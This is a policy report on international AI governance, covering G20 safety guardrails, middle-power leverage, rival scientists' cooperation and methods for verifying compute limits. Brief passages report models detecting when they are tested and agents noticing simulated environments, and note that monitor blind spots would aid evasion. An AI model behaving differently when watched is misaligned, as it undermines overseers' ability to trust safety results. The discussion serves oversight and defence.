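| Developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly | A first report within a fixed time | Reporting should stay voluntary | Rivals could use the reports to justify new restrictions |
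| Independent experts check how developers manage risks | Outside tests before release | Foreign testers would gain access to American models | Outsiders could see confidential model parameters |
| AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Security against theft and checks on risky users | Few, if each country applies the rule itself | The rule could restrict open-weight models |

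If the AI Security Institute is right, nobody can yet fully meet the first guardrail. A workable rule would have to cover its second half, which concerns whether a developer would notice a failure and how quickly the developer could stop the system.

Incident reporting looks like the best place to start. The United States and China are already setting up a channel for incidents, and a common report form would help other countries that an AI agent might attack. Each government could collect the reports under its own law, in line with the sovereignty wording in the Carolina Principles. A G20 text could define a few kinds of incident and let each member decide which agency receives the reports.

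Independent checks will be harder to agree on. A compromise would let each country approve its own testers if the testers use common methods and publish a summary of their results. Foreign inspectors would not need access to anyone's model, but other governments would have to trust that the tests were honest. Governments could check one another's testers by comparing their results on open-weight models, which anyone can test.

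The timetable is short:

- Before the Miami summit in mid-December 2026, the AI Security Institute is to publish details of the proposed standards.
- In May 2027, the UN's Global Dialogue meets in New York, where Britain could ask countries outside the G20 for their views.
- In November 2027, Burnham hosts the G20 summit in Manchester. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, suggests that events could change his schedule dramatically.

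Burnham's model is Gordon Brown, who chaired the G20 during the financial crisis. At the London summit in April 2009, leaders created the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial regulators and reviews whether members apply agreed standards. The board cannot enforce them. A similar body for AI would be a good result for the G20. But in 2009 every large economy was in trouble at once, and the American president wanted closer coordination. Trump, by contrast, has called warnings that AI threatens human existence a "HOAX" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*).

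Burnham also presents Britain as an "honest broker" with good ties to the United States, China and the EU. China may doubt this because he announced an AI defence partnership with the United States to protect critical infrastructure in the same speech in which he promised global standards. Britain could reassure China by sharing draft standards with the Chinese and US governments at the same time and by leaving export controls out of the compact.

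The British government has put international agreement ahead of a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This avoids passing a national law that clashes with a later global standard. It also weakens Britain's position, because Burnham would be asking others to accept duties that he has not imposed at home. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that ministers were struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover. A short British law on incident reporting would settle part of that argument and give other governments something to copy.

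In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, a Chatham House article, Krasodomski (2026) advises Britain to use its G20 presidency to seek global guardrails against loss of control, but says it needs the United States and China on board. He is right that guardrails meant to bind the leading developers need both countries. The United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit in November 2025 and ignored the declaration that G20 leaders adopted there. But if Britain waits for both powers to accept every guardrail, either can stop the whole plan. Burnham could instead seek a modest text from all members in Manchester and invite willing countries to sign a stricter one alongside it.

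### China's rival organisation

China is building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and Xi promoted it at a summit of Asian and Pacific economies that autumn. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it. Its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai. Chinese officials describe it as a place for countries to cooperate on innovation.

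At the same conference in Shanghai, China's economic planning agency released an action plan for AI cooperation covering eight areas, including computing, open technology and security. It also published examples of AI projects from more than 20 countries. Earlier in July, a Chinese government research academy invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods for testing AI models.

This offer matches what governments asked for in Geneva. A country that wants trained engineers and a model it can run on its own computers may get more from Shanghai than from a declaration about superintelligence. The United States has its own supply-chain group, Pax Silica. At the group's summit in June, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of AI-driven growth.

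Chan and Alden, of the London School of Economics, warn that competing regimes led by the G7 and China could split technical standards and disrupt the AI supply chain, and that new mechanisms such as the UN panel could have little effect. A split over basic terms would do the most damage to safety. If members of the Chinese organisation and of the G7 defined a serious incident differently, one side might not understand an alert from the other.

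The organisation could also spread security updates and test results to people whom no American company can reach, since many of its members will probably run Chinese open-weight models. Britain could propose that the organisation and the G20 use the same form for reporting incidents. Neither group would have to recognise the other's leadership to do that.

### What middle powers can offer or withhold

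The strongest leverage any middle power has is over chips. South Korea makes memory chips, and the Netherlands has ASML, whose chipmaking machines need German mirrors and lasers. Since 2019 the Dutch government, under American pressure, has refused to let ASML sell its most advanced machines to China.

The same threat would be much harder to use against the United States. ASML's machines contain American parts, American law restricts the export of many foreign products made with American technology, and South Korea and Taiwan rely on American military support. Stopping machine sales would also take effect slowly, because existing factories could keep producing chips. Halting memory shipments would work faster but would badly hurt South Korea's own economy. These governments would find it easier to attach conditions to new sales, such as chip tracking or a promise to report incidents, than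 to cut off a leading power.

Market access is a more ordinary tool. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to restrict a general-purpose model's access to the European market and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the EU has postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems by 16 months, which gives companies some reason to expect that it will yield to pressure.

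Countries can obtain safety tests and reports from a company by threatening to close their markets to it, but the threat would rarely persuade the company to give up a technology on which it expects its whole future to depend. Suppose a company earns $50 billion a year, a fifth of it in countries that require a safety test before release. Leaving those markets would cost it $10 billion a year, while a test that delayed all its sales by a month would cost it about $4.2 billion, so it would do better to comply. The two losses are equal at a delay of 2.4 months. The company could also sell an older model in those countries and release its newest one elsewhere.

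Countries with cheap power and available land can offer sites for data centres. The United Arab Emirates agreed in 2025 to host a campus planned to draw five gigawatts, mainly for American companies. A host could insist on inspections or an emergency shutdown procedure. A host that did this alone could lose the investment to a neighbour, so hosts would have more influence if they agreed on the same conditions.

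Britain's main asset is testing AI models. When its AI Security Institute evaluated Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026, other countries wanted to learn from it, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). The British technology secretary named France, Germany and Canada as partners. In the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), Britain and Canada promised to share information on frontier risks and explore coordinated evaluations. Burnham has since offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

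But testers need access to the models. Manthorpe described alarm among AI thinkers outside the United States when the Trump administration cut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) argues that a strategy based only on closeness to Washington looks less and less sensible, and says Britain should develop shared capability with European and Commonwealth partners. Until then, the only models middle powers can be sure of testing are open-weight ones, which they can test without anyone's permission. The best of these are a few months behind the frontier.

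Middle powers can also mediate. In 1962 eight non-aligned countries, including Sweden, India and Mexico, joined disarmament talks in Geneva and suggested a compromise on how to investigate suspected nuclear tests, but the United States and the Soviet Union did not reach agreement on it. A year later they and Britain met in Moscow and agreed within two weeks to ban all tests except underground ones, which avoided the dispute over inspections. The eight had helped keep a test ban under discussion, but the nuclear powers negotiated the final agreement without them.

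### Could a coalition go first?

Some proposals call for middle powers to act before the United States and China are ready. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reports growing interest in cooperation among these countries and recommends that Britain advance it. Enikos likewise describes Burnham's plan as a "coalition of the willing". Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, goes much further and wants every country to license AI companies, make them liable for harm, halt the most dangerous development and exclude companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements.

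The campaign against landmines is an encouraging precedent. Canada invited other governments in October 1996 to negotiate a ban, and 122 states signed the treaty in December 1997. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, but international trade in the mines fell to a very low level. The signatories could do a lot on their own because many of them had mines to destroy. But most middle powers have no frontier AI programme to stop, so a ban that covered only them would leave the race almost unchanged.

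The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited chemicals that damage the ozone layer, gave countries a stronger reason to join by restricting members' trade in those chemicals with non-members. An AI coalition could copy this by buying only from developers that report incidents and allow independent tests, wherever they are based. But the Protocol's first members included the United States, a major producer of the chemicals, whereas an AI coalition would begin without either of the main AI producers. Washington could respond with tariffs or by withholding the best American models.

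A coalition is therefore more likely to succeed with practical measures than with a ban. Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea could agree on one form for reporting incidents, accept each other's test results and put the same safety conditions into government contracts. Companies would save money by passing one test instead of six. These measures would be useful even if the United States and China never joined, and both could adopt them later without admitting defeat.

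The coalition would have to make joining easy. If its founders wrote export controls against China into the rules, Beijing would treat it as another American alliance. If they presented it as a defence against American technology, Washington would discourage its allies from taking part. Chinese and American companies could apply to have their models tested before their governments signed anything.

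### Large forums and small ones

The usual argument for small groups is that they can act quickly and fewer members can block a decision. If each member independently had a 95% chance of accepting a text, all 21 members of the G20 would accept it about a third of the time, while all 193 members of the UN would almost never accept it. Real governments influence one another, so these figures are a rough guide, but they show why universal bodies usually vote by majority or agree on vague wording.

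Small groups don't always use their advantage. When G7 leaders met in Évian, France, in June 2026, they invited the heads of the main AI companies and discussed sharing information on incidents. Their clearest commitments on AI were about protecting children online. In their texts, the leaders did not mention the G7's own reporting system for AI companies, which their ministers had updated a month earlier.

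A smaller group also cannot stop the United States or China, the two countries whose agreement matters most, from refusing limits on their own AI, and neither can the full UN. The General Assembly can outvote them, as it outvoted the United States on the scientific panel, but its resolutions do not bind them. The Security Council can pass binding decisions, but both countries can veto them.

The UN has a much better claim than the G20 to speak for people who live with AI but do not build it. Those people can lose their jobs to AI or be attacked by a runaway agent, and their governments may have no seat at the G20. They may also know about harms that the leading companies miss, such as failures in languages that few testers speak. Governments can more easily defend a rule at home if most states helped write it than if it was written by a group of rich countries.

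Speed matters more than legitimacy for incident reports and tests, so a small group could write the first version and show it to the UN afterwards. The reverse is true of decisions about which kinds of minds should exist. The Global Dialogue is the first forum on AI governance to include every UN member. It will end after the session in New York unless the General Assembly extends its mandate.

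## Can scientists from rival countries work on AI safety together?

Scientists from rival countries can safely work together on research that helps both sides prevent accidents without giving either one a new capability, a secret or a way into the other's systems. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, locks that keep anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authority. An unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. The locks did not make a weapon more powerful, and the early ones were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

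Some AI safety methods fail this test. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. This makes harmful replies less likely but also makes the model more useful, so a country that shared an improved version of the method would help its rival compete. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) discusses both examples and rates four topics by the risks of working on them with a rival.

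### Which topics pass?

The ratings below are theirs. The last column is a judgement based on them.

| Topic | Risk of giving a capability | Risk of exposing a secret | Risk of opening a way in | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols, such as a shared definition of an AI incident | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Yes |
| Verification, such as confirming how much compute a training run used | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Yes, if both sides can inspect the tools |
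| Evaluations, meaning tests of a model's abilities and safety | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate | Depends on what the test measures |
| Infrastructure, such as shared computers or software | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Shared computers fail, but public software passes |

Protocols suit cooperation between rivals best because they mostly record what both sides already know. For example, two governments could agree on how developers should protect a model's parameters from theft without revealing their own defences. The difficulty is political. Bucknall and colleagues warn that states and companies often use international standards to favour themselves. *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026) argues that Beijing wants an equal say in setting international AI standards. Chinese scientists would therefore need to help write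 a protocol from the first draft.

One side could hide a flaw in a verification tool and later use it to fake compliance. Publishing the code and paying outsiders to find flaws would make that harder.

Rivals can work together more safely on some evaluations than on others. Testers once found that telling a model to "think step by step" raised its scores on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products. Showing a rival how to improve a model's test results may therefore also help it build a better model. Tests of a model's skill with biological weapons or cyberattacks also draw on knowledge that governments guard. Tests for false or biased answers raise neither problem. Bucknall and colleagues also see less risk in testing the systems that monitor a model in use, though a list of what a monitor misses would help anyone trying to evade it.

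Sharing computers would not work because either side could use them to train dangerous AI or could install a backdoor. A shared laboratory that built advanced AI would raise the same problem on a larger scale. Software for testing AI does not raise this problem, since Britain and Singapore have already published theirs.

The paper has two limits. First, it rates risks but not benefits, so a definition of "incident" vague enough for everyone to accept would count as safe even though it would be useless. Second, all 22 authors worked at Western organisations, and Chinese reviewers might worry more about foreign inspectors in a data centre.

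### What rival scientists have produced

The best-known joint product is the International AI Safety Report, whose second edition appeared on 3 February 2026. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated an adviser, and more than 100 experts contributed. The experts had the final say over the content (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). Fattahi (2026), in an article also titled *International AI Safety Report 2026*, lists some of the findings: 23% of the best AI tools for biology could be misused, AI agents had reached the top 5% in hacking competitions, and models were becoming able to detect when they were being tested.

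The report passes the test easily because it mainly summarises published research. It still lost a major backer when the United States declined to support the second edition, although China supported it, according to Equitable Futures' newsletter article *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026). Chinese experts use the report. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing, for example, relied on it when she urged the two governments to discuss cyberattacks and biological risks.

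*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and others, 2026) sets out what researchers should study next. It came out of a meeting that Singapore's government held in May 2026. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and of Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance, though everyone took part as an individual. The priorities include safeguards for open-weight models, tests that work even if a model recognises them, and ways to check AI systems that supervise other AI systems. Helping society withstand failures gets more space than in 2025, because prevention alone had not stopped the growth in misuse.

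Senior scientists issue short joint statements through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists meetings in Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in July 2025. In Beijing, the scientists proposed red lines for AI development, including a ban on systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. In Venice, they called AI safety a "global public good".

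Tsinghua University and Brookings have held a quiet dialogue on AI and international security since October 2019. By June 2026 they had met 14 times, and each side had published three reports on terminology, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Terminology matters because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". An American who proposes talks on AI safety may be thinking of accidents while a Chinese listener is thinking of foreign spies.

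Most of this work consists of reviews, statements and lists of priorities. Joint laboratory research happens mainly through ordinary academic contacts. Bucknall and colleagues found that since 2017 American AI safety researchers have had more co-authors in China than in any other foreign country, though most American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

### Joint tests without China

Government institutes have gone further and tested models together, completing three joint exercises. Their network has ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

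| Exercise | Models | Tasks | Main finding | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading, and questions in 14 languages | Small differences in method changed the scores | The US, Britain and Singapore ran the tests |
| Languages, 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Over 6,000 translated prompts, in ten languages including English | Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English | Nine members, without the US |
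| Agents, 2025 | Two unnamed models for fraud and data leaks, two for hacking | Fraud and leaks in nine languages, plus hacking tasks | Agents passed far fewer safety tests than chatbots had | The same nine |

In the pilot, Singapore's team scored the model at 89.9% on school mathematics and the American team scored it at 96.4%. When the teams shared their code and logs, they found that they had set different limits on answer length and read the answers differently. After corrections, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2%. On reading comprehension, the American team, which had spent longer improving its prompts, scored the model more than nine points higher than Britain's team did (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). If two governments agreed on a limit based on test scores, they could disagree in good faith about whether the same model had crossed it.

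The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has since issued guidance on this problem. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to score every model's answers the same way, but to adapt the prompts when they want to measure a model's best performance.

The language exercise covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) found that safeguards in every language were within about 10 to 15% of the English level. In Mandarin and several other languages, models sometimes gave a warning but then provided some of the harmful instructions.

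In the fraud and leakage tests in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the two agents passed 46% and 23% of tasks on average. These low pass rates overstate the danger, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or could not operate its tools. Each agent attempted only 156 tasks per language, once each. The more lasting result is that the AI models grading the agents disagreed with human graders on 15 to 41% of tasks, depending on the model and language, and were usually more lenient.

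China does not belong to the network and took part in none of the exercises. Australia's institute ran its own test in Mandarin. The United States is still a member but is not listed as a participant in either 2025 exercise. Its testing body, CAISI (2026), says it will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions. The exercises therefore show that friendly governments can test models together, which is easier than testing them with a rival. But Chinese scientists could repeat most of the work, since the pilot and the language exercise used models that anyone can download.

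### Does such work change policy?

The usual precedent is the Pugwash Conferences, which began in 1957 when scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in the Canadian village of Pugwash. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares the International Dialogues to them. The Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* describes the conferences as the first modern Track 2 meetings and says they laid the groundwork for the 1963 test ban.

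There is some evidence that joint work by scientists from rival countries has contributed to arms control agreements. According to Rethinking Security (2025), a British peace and security network, American and Soviet scientists at a 1962 Pugwash meeting developed the idea of a "black box", a sealed station that would record tremors from underground nuclear tests without a foreign inspector present. That December, Khrushchev offered President Kennedy three such stations on Soviet soil. A 1972 Soviet review also listed the test ban among the agreements that grew out of Pugwash proposals, though its author was a leading member of the Soviet Pugwash group and had reason to think well of it.

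But the treaty did not use the black boxes, because it left underground tests legal. Other people also carried ideas between the two capitals. Pietrobon (2016) argues that historians overlooked Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who went to Khrushchev twice as Kennedy's emissary in 1962 and 1963. In *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018) use another historian's phrase, a "crowded stage", to describe the many such figures of the period. *Pugwash in the 21st Century* calls the organisation's effect on world politics "modest", but describes the Cold War as its time of significant achievement.

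The physicist Frank von Hippel told a Pugwash meeting that politicians are more likely to listen to scientists when the public is engaged. His first example in *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats* (von Hippel, 2025) is the test ban. Many people feared radioactive fallout after a huge American test in the Pacific in 1954, and the Cuban missile crisis later frightened the American and Soviet leaders. Pugwash most likely gave those leaders a technical option and advisers who understood the other side's objections, but it did not make them want a treaty.

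In April 2025, Bucknall and colleagues argued that verification and protocols are suitable areas for cooperation between rivals. In July 2026, Casper and Mindermann cited them to support the claim that research on managing AI's risks is often "an area of mutual interest". Like the earlier paper, the Singapore text lists verification mechanisms and risk-management standards as areas for cooperation. It also lists some risk evaluations, which Bucknall and colleagues had rated as harder to cooperate on.

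The argument reached the Singapore text through the people who made it. Mindermann, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, was a lead writer of the text, and Bucknall contributed to it. Singapore's government organised the work and published the result, which makes it an official publication. But the text is explicitly not a policy document, and no government has to act on it. The safety institutes' guidance has a stronger claim to represent governments' views, but China had no part in it.

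The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep nuclear weapons under human control, so Biden and Xi did not need the Tsinghua-Brookings dialogue to give them the idea for the similar sentence they agreed in Lima. The dialogue may still have contributed, since it was five years old by then and its participants have written about the subject.

### Leaks, caution and like-minded company

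A joint project can reveal useful methods even when its topic is harmless, because engineers who fix a test together learn how the other team works. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials said safety talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials presumably hope to learn as much about the Americans. Even companies in the same country are wary. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models.

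Whether scientists from rival countries can work together on AI safety depends on how much a rival would learn beyond what it can already read. Researchers publish a great deal of safety work, and American export rules generally exempt published research. For unpublished work, the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a sensible rule from Canada's safety institute. Evaluators should disclose their aims and methods but withhold techniques for defeating safeguards and dangerous test questions on biology or hacking.

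Some participants cannot speak freely. Soviet scientists needed their government's permission to attend Pugwash, many Chinese experts work for state institutions, and American company employees have signed confidentiality agreements. These constraints are a bigger problem for conversations about intentions than for experiments. In the 2024 pilot, the teams found out why their scores differed by reading one another's logs, so they did not have to rely on one another's explanations. A participant with close ties to a government may also be more useful than an independent one, because officials will hear what happened.

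Critics complain that these meetings gather people who already agree, and they are largely right. Scientists who attend a conference on extreme risks usually believe in them, whereas governments told the UN that they cared more about capacity-building. Organisers could invite researchers who think loss of control is unlikely and ask both camps to name, in advance, a test result that would change their minds. Officials would then give more weight to a result both camps accepted than to another jointly signed statement.

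### Projects for the next five years

The easiest project would be a fourth joint exercise that includes China. Xiao has called for joint discussions of evaluation and safety testing, and the safety institutes plan more work on agents. Chinese and American teams could each run the same harmless office tasks on two open-weight models, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo, and then compare logs. Singapore is the natural host because the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, a research academy under China's industry ministry, already contributed to Singapore's 2026 consensus. Each team could use its own computers and budget, and Singapore could pay for a small secretariat.

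Casper and Mindermann also call the misuse of open-weight models a shared international concern. Researchers want to remove dangerous knowledge from a model so thoroughly that nobody can easily train it back in. Scientists from rival countries could develop the method on invented facts instead of real biology, so neither side would handle weapons knowledge. Universities in Singapore could host the work, and the companies that publish open-weight models, including Alibaba and Amazon, have good reason to help pay for it.

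A harder project would study models that recognise when they are being tested. In the English part of the agents exercise, testers noticed at least seven cases where an agent seemed aware that its surroundings were simulated. If models behave better in situations that look like tests, safety results become less reliable, including those that governments may one day use to judge compliance. Partners could share ways of detecting this behaviour without sharing their confidential tests. Britain's AI Security Institute could fund part of this work, since it launched a £15 million alignment research programme with Canadian and private partners in 2025.

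Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that experts see room for cooperation on cybersecurity and crisis communication. Tsinghua and Brookings could extend their glossaries to the terms that an incident channel needs, such as "loss of control" and "serious". Charitable foundations could fund this work at little cost, and the two institutions could finish a first version in 2027.

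American public money is the least likely source of funding for these projects. The United States and China renewed their agreement on scientific cooperation in December 2024, but limited it to basic research and excluded AI. The agreement expires in August 2029, so the two governments will have to decide within the next three years whether to make an exception for AI safety.

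## How could each side check that the other keeps an agreement?

If the United States and China agreed to limit the compute that anyone may use to train a model, each would want to know where the other's AI chips are, what they are doing, and whether any are hidden. Chips are easier to check than the other ingredients of AI because only a few factories make them, and large numbers of them need a building and a power supply. An algorithm, by contrast, can be copied onto a USB drive by anyone.

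*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares how eight proposals for international AI agreements would bring new chips under monitoring, find chips that had escaped it, and prevent monitored chips from being used to break the rules. Seven call for a registry of chip locations, and seven call for on-site inspectors. Two offer no way to find hidden data centres.

That gap matters because a cheat can choose where to cheat. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that the overall chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance of catching it at whichever check is easiest to evade. If inspectors would catch 95% of violations in declared data centres but only 30% in hidden ones, a determined cheat would use a hidden one and face a 30% risk of being caught.

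### The main methods

The table draws on Baker and colleagues, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), and experiments from 2026. The readiness ratings are partly a matter of judgement.

| Method | How it works | Readiness | What the inspector learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Factories report each new chip, and owners report where it goes | Could start with existing sales records | Who has how many chips, and where | Misses chips sold before it began |
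| Inspections of declared data centres | Inspectors count chips and check seals and cameras | Routine at nuclear sites, new for AI | The layout and equipment of a site | A chip looks the same whatever it computes |
| Satellite images | Analysts look for large cooling equipment | In use | The place and rough size of a site | Small sites look like ordinary buildings |
| Electricity records | Utilities report large, steady loads | Needs the utilities' help | How much power a customer uses | Some factories have similar loads |
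| Security features in chips | A chip keeps a signed record of its work | On sale, but probably hackable | Potentially everything the chip does | Inspectors must trust the maker |
| Network taps | A device takes fingerprints of the data that machines exchange | Prototypes | Fingerprints, and test results on samples | Hard to install throughout a data centre |
| Power sensors | Software recognises the electrical pattern of training | Laboratory tests | The kind of work, but not its content | Needs honest recordings of permitted work |
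| Whistle-blower channels and interviews | Staff report violations in confidence | Could start soon | Whatever the staff know | Depends on how many know, and how loyal they are |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepts and hacking | In use | Potentially anything, including unrelated secrets | Hard to show to others as proof |

### How many chips could go missing?

Governments could use a registry to track each new chip from the factory through packaging to the data centre, if the few states that host the main chip-making firms took part. Existing chips would be harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch could name the owners of 15.7 million. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip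 doesn't reveal where it is, and Epoch had located only 15% of the chips, though it looked only for large sites.

Suppose a country declares one million chips, each equal to Nvidia's H100, and the inspectors' count could be wrong by 1%. Up to 10,000 chips could then be missing. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the missing chips could perform

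10,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations.

Whether that is a serious violation depends on the limit. Four of the eight proposals cap the number of operations that anyone may use to train a model, with caps ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷.

| Ceiling on a training run | Chips that could reach it in a year | Share of one million declared chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | About 80 | 0.008% |
| 10²⁵ | About 800 | 0.08% |
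| 10²⁷ | About 80,000 | 8% |

A 1% error is tolerable under the loosest ceiling but far too large under the strictest. The strict ceiling also makes inspections more expensive. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of registered chips have left their declared sites, inspectors would have to pick about 300 at random and find all of them where they were declared. To be equally confident that fewer than 0.008% have left, they would have to do the same for about 37,500. Neither check would detect unregistered chips.

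These are worst cases. Some missing chips will have broken down, and others will be clerical errors. A secret project would also have to link its chips together and find people to run them. But it could train for longer than a year.

### Finding hidden data centres

About 10,000 H100 chips draw 10 megawatts, and they need cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a small building. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which software examining satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample but missed all four smaller ones. A 1-megawatt site can use the same cooling equipment as a hospital or a hotel.

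Satellites would therefore be most useful for policing the loosest ceiling, since 80,000 chips would draw about 80 megawatts. A data centre too small for satellites to recognise could still break a ceiling of 10²⁵. Koopmanschap and Barten admit that the 10-megawatt figure rests on a single open study, and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also think inspectors could not entirely rule out a site with 100,000 chips if a government worked hard to hide it.

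Electricity records can narrow the search, but they are rarely conclusive. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power day and night.

A large secret project needs many people, any of whom might talk. If each of 500 employees independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would is more than 99%. With 50 employees, it falls to about 40%. Real employees don't act independently, because a government can pick loyal ones and threaten their families. So Harack and colleagues advise against relying on personnel alone to verify an agreement, but point out that states could set up personnel-based checks quickly.

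Intelligence agencies already watch rival AI programmes without needing permission, but their findings are hard to use in public. A government that accuses its rival of hiding a data centre may have to reveal an informant to prove it.

### Checking what the chips are doing

A declared data centre could train a forbidden model between serving customers, so inspectors need to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model to answer requests). Training repeatedly updates the model's parameters, which leaves a distinctive pattern in the current the chips draw.

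For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. His software learned what permitted work looks like and flagged anything that looked different. It caught all 188 episodes of training that he had hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

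Earlier software had learned from examples of both kinds of work. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) also measured current and reached 97% accuracy. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) used readings that chips report about themselves and reached 98%. Both methods did worse on some disguises that were not in their training examples. According to Kimpson, the second method caught only 43% in the worst case.

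His own method has a different weakness. If an operator secretly trains a model while the inspectors record "permitted" work, the software can learn to treat training as permitted. Inspectors could test the software by training a model themselves, but this would not expose every such trick.

A test on one chip also leaves open whether the method would work in a data centre. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, sensors on 100,000 chips would raise about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run keeps thousands of chips busy together, but nobody has shown that this works at scale. The model in Kimpson's test had 168 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a frontier model. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) looks for the rhythm of training in the power supply of a whole data centre, which would need far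 fewer sensors, but its power readings come from a mathematical model.

Inspectors could also re-run some of a data centre's computations. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes devices that fingerprint all data entering or leaving a data centre. A fingerprint is a short code that changes if the data changes but doesn't reveal the data. Inspectors would later pick some fingerprints at random and ask the operator for the data behind them. They would then repeat the declared computation on a separate machine and check whether the results matched.

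Until recently, it seemed that if inspectors reran a data centre's computations, the outputs might never match the originals exactly, because different chips round numbers differently and small errors build up. An operator could hide other work within whatever mismatch the inspectors tolerated. Cankaya (2026) reproduced the outputs of language models exactly in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, even when using software on one type of Nvidia chip to imitate another type. The result covers inference, so it would help to show that a data centre answered the requests it declared and did nothing else.

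Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps on a data centre's outside connections would cost less than 0.01% as much as the data centre itself. Machines inside the building exchange far more data, and he expects that taps there would have to be introduced gradually.

The chips could keep the records themselves, which would give inspectors the fullest view. Nvidia and Huawei already include or plan some of the necessary security features. But Baker and colleagues expect attackers to be able to defeat current versions, and Harack and colleagues note that nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged backdoors in a chip made for the Chinese market, so Beijing is unlikely to let American chips be used to verify Chinese compliance. *A system overview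 for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, describes a system that avoids the problem by using simple devices, which each side can secure for itself, to take and compare the fingerprints. The complicated chips would only repeat the calculations.

### How ready are the tools?

Harack and colleagues concluded in July 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. The researchers expected rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain hard to verify even then. They thought engineers might design, build and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months of focused work, while new features inside the chips would take several years.

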